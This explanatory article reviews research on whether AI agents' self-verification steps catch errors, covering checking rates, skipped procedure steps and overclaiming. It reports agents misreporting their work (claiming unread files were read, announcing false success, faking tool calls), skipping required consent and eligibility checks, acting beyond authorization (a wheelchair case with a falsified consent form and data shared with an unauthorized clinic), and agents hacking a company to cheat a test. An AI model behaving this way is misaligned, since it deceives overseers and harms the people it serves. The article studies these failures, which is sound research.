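# Do self-verification steps in AI agent workflows catch errors?

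## What is a self-verification step, and how can anyone tell whether it works?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly uses tools and reads the results until it reports that the job is finished. A self-verification step is any action the agent takes during this process to gather evidence about whether its own work is right, or to judge whether it is. Examples include running a test suite, opening a file to check its contents, and rereading an answer for mistakes.

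Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to the company's programming agent Claude Code, warns that an agent with no check to run can only judge whether its work "looks done", which leaves the user to find every mistake. Many users therefore tell the agent to run the tests or review its output before it finishes. A step that the instructions or workflow require is a prescribed check.

A run recorded in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows how the parts fit together. The agent had to finish a proof that n + m = m + n by filling two gaps in a file written for Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and then get the file to compile. It wrote out a complete proof, ran the compiler and listed the files in the folder. The compiler reported an error on line 13, and the compiled file that the task asked for did not exist. The agent worked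 out that it had applied one assumption the wrong way round, rewrote that part and ran the compiler again. This time there was no error and the compiled file was there, so the agent declared the task complete.

The model in such a run only produces text. The software around it, called the harness (some papers say "scaffold"), supplies the tools, the instructions and the rules for finishing. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each time the harness queries the model, the model either requests a tool call, such as a command to run, or writes a message to the user. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the text so far and queries the model again. A message to the user ends the loop. If that message says the work is done, nothing in the basic loop checks that claim against the state of the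 work. The full record of a run, with every message, action and result, is called its trajectory.

### Kinds of check

Rereading takes the least work of any check. The agent looks over its code or answer and judges whether it is correct, without gathering new evidence. If the model misread the task while writing, it may well misread it again while reviewing.

Running the project's existing tests gives the agent an outside check, because other people decided what results those tests should expect. However, they decided this before the agent's change, so the tests may not cover the new behaviour. The agent can write new tests that do, but then it also chooses the expected results, which makes it its own "test oracle", the software engineering term for whatever determines the correct result of a test.

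Inspecting files or system state means checking directly whether a file exists, whether a server responds, or which lines changed. These checks establish facts, though usually narrow ones. The Coq example is so clear because compiling the file was nearly the whole task, which is true of few jobs. Finally, an agent can go through a checklist of requirements and mark each as met. Each mark is only as reliable as the evidence behind it, and if the agent gathered none, completing the checklist amounts to rereading the work.

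Researchers define verification differently. Luo and colleagues count a step as verification only if the agent obtains outside evidence about the finished work. Printing a file to look at it qualifies, but remarking that the code "looks correct" does not. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks the strongest check the agent ran at the end of each piece of work. Relevant tests rank highest, followed by unrelated tests, a manual try-out, a build alone, and no check at all. An agent that only confirms that its output file exists has verified its work by Luo and colleagues' definition, but ranks low in *FeatureArc*. A claim that agents "almost always verify" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

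### What has to go right

For a check to help, several things have to happen. First, the agent has to run it. Then the check has to expose the fault. Luo and colleagues give the example of a start-up script that waits for a database. The script splits the database's address incorrectly, mistaking the machine name and port for the database name. A syntax check would pass this script, but running it on a realistic address reveals the error immediately.

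The agent must also read the result correctly. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, ten agents built software features in stages, and 367 stages ended with the agent's last test failing. In 321 of those stages, the agent blamed the failure on something unrelated or on a problem that existed before it started. Running the same test on the starting code would have settled the question, but the agent had done so in only 23 of the 321. Many of the dismissals may have been right, though the agents mostly had no way of knowing it, since nearly half of the stages that ended on a failing test still passed the researchers' own hidden tests of the new behaviour.

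After detecting an error, an agent still has to repair it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a study of models solving school mathematics problems, splits self-correction into detecting that a solution is wrong, locating the first faulty step and producing a correct solution. An agent can succeed at the first task and fail at the other two. The Coq compiler made the faulty step easy to locate by printing a line number, but a wrong total at the bottom of a spreadsheet doesn't show where the mistake is.

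The agent also has to report truthfully. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking agent that finishes by saying "Your flight has been booked". Finding out whether the booking exists requires checking the airline's database rather than relying on that message. An overclaim is a report of work or checking that the agent's own trajectory shows it did not do. A silent failure, by contrast, is wrong work that looks finished and that the agent says succeeded. An agent can run every check, describe each one accurately and still deliver a silent failure because the checks missed the fault.

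Self-verification can fail at several stages, and the losses multiply. In an invented example, an agent checks 90% of its wrong work, the check exposes 60% of the faults in that work, and the agent repairs half of the exposed faults. None of these rates looks disastrous, but together they mean that only about 27% of the wrong work gets fixed (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5).

### Why a success rate is not enough

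Benchmarks for agents mostly measure how often the finished work is right. That success rate does not show on its own whether checking works, even for an agent that checks a lot and succeeds a lot. A run can succeed because the check caught a mistake and the agent fixed it, or because the first attempt was already right and there was nothing to catch. A run can fail because the check missed a mistake, because the agent could not repair a mistake the check found, or because the agent broke work that was already right.

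*What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that solved the same bug-fixing task, one in 10 steps with no failed actions and the other in 49 steps with repeated failures and recoveries. Each counts as one success. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) compares 60 pairs of agents whose success rates were within one percentage point of each other. Every pair differed clearly on at least two of six measures of how the agents worked, which included the number of test runs. Counting test runs doesn't show whether self-verification works either, because a test run can be useless.

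Judging whether a self-verification step works requires ground truth, meaning a verdict on the work that does not depend on the agent, such as the result of a hidden test suite or an exact measurement. The verdict has to apply to the work as it stood when the agent checked it, because the agent may change the work afterwards.

Luo and colleagues get such a verdict by replaying each trajectory. They rerun the agent's recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment, stop where the agent first has a complete solution, and run the benchmark's official grader on the result. The run in the Coq example ended well, so its final outcome alone would not show that the first proof was wrong. On replay, the grader fails that proof, which confirms that the error the compiler then reported was genuine.

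The method worked mechanically in 98% of the replays, but its choice of when to check the solution is less reliable. Three language models read each trajectory and vote on where the first complete solution appears. All three gave the same answer only 74% of the time. Two matching votes were enough in most other cases, but deciding what counts as "complete" requires judgement, and checking a few commands earlier or later might change the verdict.

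*Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) avoids that choice by grading the code after every command, which makes it possible to see what agents do after their own tests pass. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, ran about 18 more commands. In one of the two harnesses, it then submitted exactly the code it already had in at least 80% of runs. The extra commands in those runs look like diligence in a trajectory but made no difference to the final score.

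Hidden tests can be wrong too. Shu and colleagues point out that code can pass permissive tests without doing what the developer wanted. Ground truth here means a verdict that is independent but can still be mistaken.

### Four rates

Four rates describe how well checking works. Calculating them requires a verdict on whether the work was right and a record of what the check showed. Each rate is a conditional probability, written P(A | B) and read as "the probability of A, given B". The work is either right or wrong when the agent checks it, and the check either flags an error or passes the work. These definitions follow Luo and colleagues, who also allow for the rare checks that gave no usable result.

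- The detection rate is P(flag | wrong), the share of wrong work that the check shows to be wrong.
- Error-signal precision is P(wrong | flag), the share of error signals that concern work which really is wrong.
- Pass reliability is P(right | pass), the share of passed work that really is right.
- The repair rate is P(right at the end | wrong, flag), the share of detected errors that the agent goes on to fix.

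Luo and colleagues count an error as detected if the output contains evidence of it, even when the agent fails to notice. If an agent overlooks a plain error message, its detection rate therefore doesn't fall, and the oversight is counted as a failed repair.

The detection rate has to be read alongside the false-alarm rate, P(flag | right), because a check that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) calls the detection rate recall, and instead of the false-alarm rate it uses specificity, the share of right answers that the model leaves alone, which is one minus the false-alarm rate.

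These two rates belong to the check. Somebody who has just received work with a pass on it wants to know something else, namely pass reliability, and that also depends on how much of the work was wrong to begin with. Bayes' rule gives the connection. Let w be the share of work that is wrong, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Work that is right and passes makes up (1 − w)(1 − f) of the total. Work that is wrong and passes anyway makes up w(1 − d). Together they are everything that passes, so

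P(right | pass) = (1 − w)(1 − f) / [(1 − w)(1 − f) + w(1 − d)]

In a hypothetical example, a check catches 60% of wrong work and flags 10% of correct work. It runs on two batches of 100 pieces each, an easy one with 40 wrong pieces and a hard one with 70.

| | Easy batch | Hard batch |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, flagged | 24 | 42 |
| Wrong, passed | 16 | 28 |
| Right, flagged | 6 | 3 |
| Right, passed | 54 | 27 |
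| Pass reliability | 54 of 70 (77%) | 27 of 55 (49%) |
| Error-signal precision | 24 of 30 (80%) | 42 of 45 (93%) |

With the same check, a pass is decent evidence that the work is right in the easy batch, but in the hard batch slightly less than half of the work that passes is right. Error flags become more reliable as the work gets worse, because there is less correct work to flag by mistake.

The check is still useful on the hard batch. Without it, a piece of work from that batch has a 30% chance of being right, and a pass raises this to 49%. In either batch, a pass multiplies the odds that the work is right by (1 − f)/(1 − d), which here is 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. Passed work from the hard batch is less reliable because its odds were lower before the check. If the check caught 90% of wrong work instead of 60%, the multiplier would be 9, and 79% of the passed work in the hard batch would be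 right.

The calculation assumes that d and f stay the same as the work gets harder, but with real agents they may change, since a task that is hard to do can also be hard to check. The effect still appears in tests of real agents. Luo and colleagues found that the small model Qwen3.5-9B caught a larger share of its errors than GPT-5.5 did, yet its passes were less than half as reliable because far fewer of its first attempts were right.

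Catching an error does not fix it. Luo and colleagues write the final success rate as the share of work that was right at first, plus the share that went from wrong to right, minus the share that went from right to wrong. If the agent in the invented example repairs half of the errors it catches and spoils nothing, the easy batch goes from 60 right pieces to 72 and the hard batch from 30 to 51. But six right pieces in the easy batch set off a false alarm, and the agent can ruin them by trying to repair them. An agent can also ruin right work without a false alarm. Yang and colleagues found that the changes the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash made after its own tests had passed broke working code more often than they repaired faulty code.

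## Do agents carry out the checks they are told to do?

Office work is good for measuring how often agents skip required checks, because airlines, banks and clinics have standard operating procedures that list what staff must check before they act. A procedure might require an employee to look up a booking date before refunding a ticket, or to verify a company's registration before accepting it as a customer. An agent doing the same job gets the procedure in its instructions. Each required lookup is a call to a particular tool, so the trajectory shows whether the agent made it.

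Agents make most of the verification calls they are told to make, but they skip enough that a correct result is weak evidence that the agent followed the procedure.

### The business-vetting experiment

*One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) tested this in 15,475 trials. The trials used 13 sets of tasks from *SOP-Bench* (2025), a collection of more than 2,000 business tasks with expert-written procedures, simulated tools and known right answers. The sets covered subjects such as dangerous goods, patient intake and vetting companies. The agents ran on four models whose weights anyone can download: the small Ministral 3 8B and the much larger DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5.

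Each model did every task once in each of two setups. In one, the agent's prompt contained the whole procedure from the start, with words like MUST marking the requirements and the exact tool named for each step. In the other, a server released the same procedure one step at a time, and the agent had to carry out each step and report a result before it could see the next.

Schabert and Peters count a run as following the procedure if the agent called at least half of the tools the procedure expects for that task. Grounded accuracy is the share of all runs that followed the procedure and gave the right answer. A right answer from any other run is "ungrounded", or a shortcut. Ordinary accuracy is therefore grounded accuracy plus the share of shortcuts among all runs.

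When the prompt included the whole procedure, agents took shortcuts in 2.1–4.5% of runs, depending on the model. In business vetting, shortcuts made up 31–49% of the correct answers. According to the paper's introduction, agents reached these answers without running any of the prescribed verification tools, but the measure would also count an agent that called two of five expected tools as taking a shortcut. An agent that called three of the five would count as following the procedure, whatever it did with the results. Business vetting was the extreme case, and by a rough count from the published figures, it supplied about half of all the shortcuts across the main analysis's 12 sets of tasks.

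The table compares results when the prompt contained the whole procedure (first figure in each cell) with results when the server revealed it step by step (second figure).

| Model | Runs that followed the procedure | Grounded accuracy | Correct in business vetting, out of 90 (shortcuts among them) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 61.0% → 67.5% | 50 (22) → 39 (3) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 78.6% → 79.0% | 73 (36) → 35 (0) |
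| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 84.8% → 82.0% | 65 (20) → 50 (0) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 85.5% → 83.8% | 71 (34) → 54 (0) |

Agents clearly stopped abandoning the procedure wholesale, with shortcuts falling to 0.2–0.3% of runs, partly because the server holds back each step until the agent has reported on the one before. However, the share of runs that called every expected tool fell from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5. Schabert and Peters regard this stricter count as unreliable because SOP-Bench doesn't record which tools each task needs, and they had to infer some of the expected lists. It is therefore unclear whether the larger models became more thorough.

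Accuracy did not rise along with compliance. Counting all correct answers, including those reached by shortcuts, the three larger models lost between 2.5 and 4.7 percentage points. Ministral gained 2.3 points, which is within the noise, so most of its gain in grounded accuracy came from replacing shortcuts with properly supported answers. The effect varied widely with the type of procedure. Grounded accuracy rose by about 40 points on average in detecting faked web traffic, where agents had often ignored the procedure. It fell by about 22 points in classifying videos, probably because that procedure branches and an agent that sees one step at a time can't look ahead. Stepwise delivery also cost two to three times as much per run.

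### How much do agents skip elsewhere?

Much of the other evidence comes from τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, which simulate customer service. A model plays the customer, and the agent has a policy document and tools for reading and changing accounts. These benchmarks mainly grade the final state of the database, so an agent that refunds an eligible ticket without checking eligibility can get full marks.

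*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) re-examines six models' runs on the airline tasks. For each change to a booking, a program works out which lookup the policy required and checks whether the agent had already made it, or another that would give the same information. Among runs that changed a booking and ended in the right state, 8–17% lacked a required lookup. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) applies a similar test to GPT-5.4 but counts individual changes instead of runs. In GPT-5.4's successful runs, 25.4% of changes to airline bookings and 47.6% of changes to retail orders were made without a lookup the policy required.

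Kang and colleagues also graded 160 runs of telecom support against a fuller list of requirements. The agent had to identify the customer, diagnose the fault before trying to fix it, get consent, apply the fixes in the right order, and then confirm that they had worked. It solved the customer's problem in 79 runs, but met every requirement that applied in only 28 of those.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports the highest figures, with violations in 27–78% of three models' successful runs on τ-bench. These are not rates of skipped checks, because the paper defines violations much more broadly than the other studies do, including misstating the policy to the customer and ignoring the customer's preferences. Another language model judged most of the cases.

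This also happens outside customer service. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) contains 47 simulated cases built from the records of real patient advocates, who help patients get equipment and appointments from insurers and clinics. As the agent takes each action, software checks whether the agent has the necessary permission and supporting evidence. Fourteen models made 1,974 runs, of which 921 achieved all the required outcomes. In 254 of those (28%), the agent broke at least one rule.

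Agents that completed more tasks were not reliably better at following rules. Claude Opus 5 had the highest completion rate, at 81.6% of runs, but broke a rule in 36% of the runs it completed. GPT-5.6 Terra completed far fewer runs and broke a rule in only 14% of those. *MANTRA* (2026) tested six models on 285 tasks with automatically generated compliance checks, and none reached very high compliance.

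### Which steps go missing

Where failures to get consent have been counted, they are the most common kind. They accounted for 1,122 of 1,365 permission failures (82%) in the patient-advocacy cases. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a system for blocking tool calls that break a policy, reports a similar pattern on τ²-bench. The largest category of blocked calls was authorization failures. In 338 of these 572 cases, the agent was about to change an account without the customer's confirmation.

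Agents also do the right things in the wrong order. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) gave seven models procedures that needed 2 to 50 tool calls, and separately scored whether the agent took the right branch, passed the right values, made the right number of calls and made them in the right order. Every model scored lowest on order. In office work, for example, an agent might change a record before checking eligibility, so the check can only reveal a mistake the agent has already made.

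A count of tool calls would mark an agent as compliant even if it ran a required verification and then acted against the result. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work under long policy documents, reports agents that did this even though they already had every fact they needed for the right decision. It also reports agents that skipped a required verification and carried on as though it had passed. According to *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), SOP-Bench's own grader accepts some faulty runs without checking the values that the agent passed to its tools.

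### Why do agents test code but skip a lookup?

Agents that choose their own checks seem to check their work far more often. Luo and colleagues found that agents doing command-line tasks chose to do so 99.53% of the time.

Some of this gap comes from how checks are counted. Luo and colleagues give credit for any check that gathers outside evidence, whereas a procedure names particular checks, and an agent fails if it misses one. Agents do fairly well at procedures too when each requirement is counted separately. In the telecom runs that succeeded, GPT-5.4 met 86.4% of the individual requirements, but it met all of them in only 35% of those runs. An agent that met each of seven requirements with a probability of 86.4%, independently of the others, would meet all seven 36% of the time (0.864⁷). The close match is partly luck, since real tasks vary in their number of requirements and real lapses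 probably cluster.

But counting probably doesn't explain the whole difference. None of these experiments gave the same agents both prescribed and self-chosen checks on the same task, so any explanation of the rest is partly conjecture, though some explanations fit the evidence better than others.

In the patient-advocacy cases, agents do not appear to have skipped checks to save effort. Runs with skipped checks were longer than compliant runs, at 80 steps against 56. Case difficulty could explain some of that gap, because hard cases take longer and offer more chances to skip a check. But in 75 pairs of runs matched by model and case, the run that skipped a check still took six more steps on average, and it was the shorter one in only a third of the pairs. Asking a patient for permission would have used one action out of a budget of 150.

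With less reasoning, agents can still often complete a task, but they seem to follow the required procedure less reliably. When Vasudevan and colleagues set the model Muse Spark 1.2 to minimal reasoning, the share of runs that reached the required outcomes fell only from 52.5% to 44.0%, but the share that also followed every rule fell from 44.0% to 17.0%. Among the runs that reached the required outcomes, the proportion that broke a rule therefore rose from about 16% to about 61%.

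There is little evidence on whether agents skip checks because they are tedious. An agent that behaved like a bored clerk would presumably drop repeated calls and so make too few. Elkoussy and Perez's models did better on the number of calls than on their order, which is slight evidence against this explanation. However, dropping a call can also disrupt the order, so the order score may partly reflect missing calls.

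It is unclear whether agents break more rules when their procedures are longer. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, argues that the rules in a long list compete for the model's attention, so that it forgets some of them within a few steps, but it doesn't measure this. The patient-advocacy results are consistent with that claim. The share of completed runs that broke a rule rose from 11% in the easiest cases to 45% in the hardest, but those cases were harder in several ways at once. By contrast, all six models in *MANTRA* did worse on the tasks taken from τ-bench than on the rest, even though the τ-bench tasks had shorter manuals and fewer tools, apparently because the tools themselves were more complicated.

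How a procedure is laid out may matter more than its length. In one variant of the telecom experiment, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the procedure as a graph of the steps and the permitted moves between them. The agent solved 78 problems instead of 79, but 63 of those runs met every requirement, up from 28, so it had evidently been capable of the steps it missed before. In the retail tasks, however, using the graph lowered the share of problems that the agent solved on all four attempts from 57.5% to 35%.

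Not knowing the rules explains only some of the permission failures. In the patient-advocacy cases, agents could open a guide on when to obtain consent. Those that read it still had a permission failure in 29% of runs, compared with 39% for those that didn't.

The explanation that fits the omitted lookups best is that they seemed unnecessary. Rabinovich and colleagues describe a customer who wants to cancel a booking and mentions having made it that morning. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours, and in several runs the agent cancelled without looking up the booking date. In another test, a patient using a clinic's appointment assistant remarks in passing, "I am a Gold member", and nearly every agent they tested calculated the payment without checking the membership. In both cases, the user had already given the agent the information that the lookup would verify, but the user had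 an interest in the result.

In a side experiment that fits the same pattern, Schabert and Peters gave DeepSeek V3.2 the SOP-Bench procedures first in ordinary prose and then in the version with explicit requirements, named tools and decision thresholds. Accuracy rose from 61% to 83%, but shortcuts also rose, from 0.3% of correct answers to 5.1%, even though the second version put more emphasis on calling the tools. Their explanation is that the clearer rules let the model work out the answer from the case details without calling any tools.

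If this is right, it would also help to explain the contrast with programming. An agent may treat a customer's membership level as settled once the customer has stated it, whereas running a newly written program is the obvious way to find out whether it works. This is still conjecture, and a proper test would give the same agents the same request with and without the customer's remark, then compare how often they looked up the level. It also can't explain every failure. Elkoussy and Perez used tools with names like "tool_a" that performed arithmetic for the final answer, and agents still got the order wrong even though they had little reason to treat any step as unnecessary.

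### Does it matter if the answer is right?

Someone who only wants the right answer may not care how the agent got it. If the customer did book that morning, looking up the date would not have changed the answer.

Agents that skip the procedure usually don't get the right answer. Schabert and Peters' figures imply that, when the prompt contained the whole procedure, runs that skipped most of it were right only 19–42% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 80–92% for runs that followed it. Shortcuts, where an agent skips the procedure and still gets the right answer, are therefore a minority, and looking only at successes misses most runs that skipped the procedure.

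This doesn't prove that skipping caused the errors, because agents tended to abandon the procedure on harder tasks, which they might have got wrong anyway. The stepwise condition comes closer to testing this by making agents follow the procedure on those same tasks. Overall accuracy didn't improve, which supports that objection. In business vetting, DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 73 correct answers out of 90 to 35.

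That score may be unreliable. Schabert and Peters left out a fourteenth set of tasks, on warehouse inspection, because a bug made its barcode tool contradict the answer key in 62 of 150 cases. DeepSeek scored 57% on it with the procedure in the prompt and 45% with stepwise delivery, because the first agent ignored the tool and read the barcode result directly from the task data. The business-vetting data may also give away the answers, though nobody has shown that it does. A real applicant with something to hide would try to keep such clues out of the paperwork.

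The objection's main weakness is that a lookup helps only when a claim is false, and a benchmark full of honest customers contains few false claims. Kang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on 20 airline tasks in which a persuasive customer makes false claims about what they are entitled to, and the customer got a forbidden change in 20% of attempts. Adding a checker that accepted only evidence from tools reduced this to 8.7%. Rabinovich and colleagues estimate that even with τ²-bench's ordinary mix of airline customers, policy violations account for about a quarter of all failed runs. Agents sometimes make false claims themselves. Anand and colleagues saw agents invent an "urgent reason" for a trip because the travel rules required one for business class.

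A good outcome doesn't undo the harm of misrepresenting a patient's consent. In one patient-advocacy case, a man needed a mobility scooter. The agent obtained everything the case required in 16 runs, but in all 16 it submitted a consent form containing a false statement about what he had agreed to. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 asked for and received permission to deal with the patient's primary care office. It then ticked a box saying he had reviewed how to withdraw his consent, which it had never raised with him. Later it booked an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic that he had not authorized, gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, and told the staff that he had signed a consent covering the visit.

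## When an agent says it has checked its work, is that true?

The agent in the wheelchair case told a clinic something false about its client. Agents also misreport their own work to the people they work for, often enough that an agent's claim to have completed a check is weak evidence that it did. In real programming sessions, though, the most common misreport was overstating the results of work the agent had done. Agents much less often claimed to have taken actions they hadn't.

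### Four ways to be wrong

Suppose an agent reports that all the tests pass. It may have made up the output without running them, which is invented evidence. It may have run half of them but written that it ran them all, which is an explicit false claim. It may have run half and reported only those results, leaving the reader to assume that the rest passed too, which is an undisclosed gap. Or it may have run them all and reported the results accurately, but the tests missed a fault, so its belief that the program works is an honest mistake.

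Researchers can identify invented evidence, false claims and undisclosed gaps by comparing the agent's report with its trajectory, without establishing whether the agent meant to deceive anyone. An honest mistake leaves no mismatch between the two, so to find such a mistake, researchers need ground truth about the work.

### Did the agent read what it said it read?

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark called OverclaimBench, in which an agent must review a folder of files, write a one-page brief and explain how it scoped the review. The agent can only read a file by calling a tool, so the trajectory clearly shows which files' contents it received.

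Each of the five reviews gives the agent a folder of files. The agent audits the security of a billing service (100 files), examines an infrastructure configuration (100), decides whether a payments service is ready for release (221), checks a collection of mathematical proofs (240) or turns a software team's backlog into a plan (519). Twelve models attempted each review 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three that involved code, leaving 1,140 runs. Every folder fitted within the context windows of the eight proprietary models, so lack of space can't explain the files they left unread.

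The measure of reading is lenient. A file counts as "touched" if the agent saw at least one line that appears in no other file, even if it saw that line in search results. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol read only 57% of the lines in 240 proofs but touched every proof, so its claim to have read them all counted as true.

Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). Skipping files isn't dishonest if the agent tells the reader, since a sensible reviewer might search for the risky parts and skim the rest. Agents disclosed the gap in 152 of these runs, explicitly claimed a full review in 409, and left the gap undisclosed in 213. Smyth and colleagues call the last two outcomes misleading. Together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, or 55% of all runs.

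Some of the false claims were far from the truth. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 said it had read all 221 modules of the payments service, "not a sample", when it had never opened 46 of them. An agent can also leave a gap undisclosed while making only true statements. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but an agent can compile a file without seeing its contents, and GPT-5.6-terra never saw the contents of 85 files.

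On this benchmark, claims of a full review were true at most 47% of the time. That figure assumes that all 366 runs that touched every file claimed a full review, which would make 409 of 775 claims false. If some of those runs made no such claim, the share of true claims would be lower.

The models' reviews were misleading in different ways. The last column of this table is the share of incomplete reviews that contained a false claim or an undisclosed gap.

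| Model | Incomplete reviews | False claim | Gap undisclosed | Gap admitted | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 36 | 0 | 25 | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 31 | 8 | 21 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 35 | 5 | 20 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 39 | 1 | 13 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 8 | 54 | 20 | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 42 | 5 | 10 | 82% |
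| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 48 | 14 | 13 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 42 | 15 | 10 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 28 | 46 | 8 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 34 | 22 | 3 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 44 | 31 | 3 | 96% |

Grok-4.6 made by far the fewest explicit false claims, but that count alone overstates its honesty because it mostly didn't mention that its review was incomplete. Claude Opus 5 always said how much it had covered, but when its review was incomplete, it was wrong more often than right.

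Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each folder to measure how many agents missed when they left files unread. Runs in which the agent falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for runs in which it opened every file. The false claim itself doesn't cause the misses. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't. Runs in which the agent admitted a gap missed the most (76.8%), apparently in part because many of them were proof reviews, where the defects were hard to spot. Readers of those reports, however, knew that the review was incomplete.

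An agent can also read a file without checking it. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof, it approved the proof in some runs. In those runs, it restated the faulty step correctly without mentioning the change, and said it had checked the argument line by line. The trajectory shows that the model received the proof, but no tool record can show whether it examined each line. This makes its claim much harder to test than a claim to have opened a file.

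### Does sharing out the reading help?

Many agents can start subagents, which are other agents that each do part of the job and report back. Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 reviews with three Claude and three GPT models. In half of the runs, they told the agents to give subagents substantial parts of the work, and in the other half, to do everything themselves.

Subagents made the reviews better. The average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, the share of lines read from 67.0% to 87.3%, and the share of planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

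Delegation led to fewer misleading reviews, even though the previous result makes it sound as though agents became less honest. Out of 600 reviews in each condition, the number that were incomplete fell from 342 to 195, and the number that misled the reader fell from 276 to 183. Claude Sonnet 5 was the exception, with 45 misleading reviews when it worked alone and 48 when it delegated.

Admissions of a gap fell from 66 to 12. A plausible reason is that the main agent sees only what its subagents report, so it may not know what they skipped. The measure combines what all the agents in a run read, so a main agent that repeated a subagent's false claim in good faith would still count as having made one. Such honest mistakes are hard to distinguish from deliberate false claims, which is a good reason not to treat these percentages as rates of lying.

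These rates also don't describe agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues designed the reviews to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler folders didn't reliably produce overclaims. They also relied on another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to decide whether each report admitted the gap. They asked it about each incomplete review eight times, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91% of them, but this consistency doesn't show that the verdicts were right.

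All of this depends on the trajectory being genuine. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation group METR into agents that hacked the company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

### What agents misreport in real work

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) examined 20,574 sessions in which developers used programming agents such as Cursor and Claude Code on their own projects. A language model picked out 16,118 episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its work, typically by announcing success too early. An agent might say that a deployment had succeeded, and the developer's next message would show that it had failed.

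This method finds only the false reports that a developer noticed and complained about. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) also looked for those nobody had mentioned. (They are a different team from the one that wrote *Done, But Still Working*.) They drew sessions at random from SWE-chat, one of the two collections of logs that Tang and colleagues had used, and took one work report from each session. They compared the claims in each report with the record of the preceding work.

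Of 435 agent reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the record contradicted or did not fully support. Failing to test something did not by itself count as unfaithful. Most of the 162 reports had more than one unfaithful claim, with 62 containing one, 43 containing two, and 57 containing three or more. The developers in SWE-chat chose to publish their logs, so the figure may not hold for other users or for company projects.

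Yang and colleagues studied what kinds of false claims agents make, using a separate set of cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then conceded that the user was right. They sorted 339 claims into four categories, and a few claims fell into more than one.

Overstated success accounted for 235 claims (69.3%). In 110 of these, the agent said something was complete or correct when part of it was missing or wrong. In 71, it promised behaviour that failed under a condition that was part of the job. In 56, it treated a narrow result as proof of a wider one. One agent used a mock client instead of the real program to test whether a plugin would start. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung when the user tried it straight away.

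In 45 claims (13.3%), the agent misreported what it had observed, such as by giving a wrong count or reporting a "clean" result that the check hadn't established. Another 42 (12.4%) were faulty technical explanations, where the agent presented a guess as the established cause of a problem or stated a false rule about how a tool behaves. In the remaining 28 claims (8.3%), the agent attached real evidence to the wrong thing. For example, one agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health result was for the previous version.

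Only 13 of the 339 claims misdescribed an action, for instance by reporting an edit that hadn't happened. In OverclaimBench, agents routinely claimed to have read files they had never opened. These results are compatible because the 339 claims were ones that users had challenged. Users can easily see that a button doesn't work, but they would have to search the trajectory to discover that an agent hadn't read a file. Claims that users challenged will therefore include few false accounts of reading, however common those are.

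An agent's report can be wrong even when nearly everything in it is true. In one case, a developer wanted an agent to update a pull request, a proposed set of changes waiting to join a project. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests, all of which passed, pushed the result and reported "Done". The developer then saw that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent had pushed to a new branch in the main project, but the pull request was tracking a branch in a contributor's own copy. The tests were real and relevant to the code, but they couldn't show where the agent had pushed it. After another push that changed nothing, the agent found the right copy and pushed the work there, and this time it checked that the pull request pointed to the new version.

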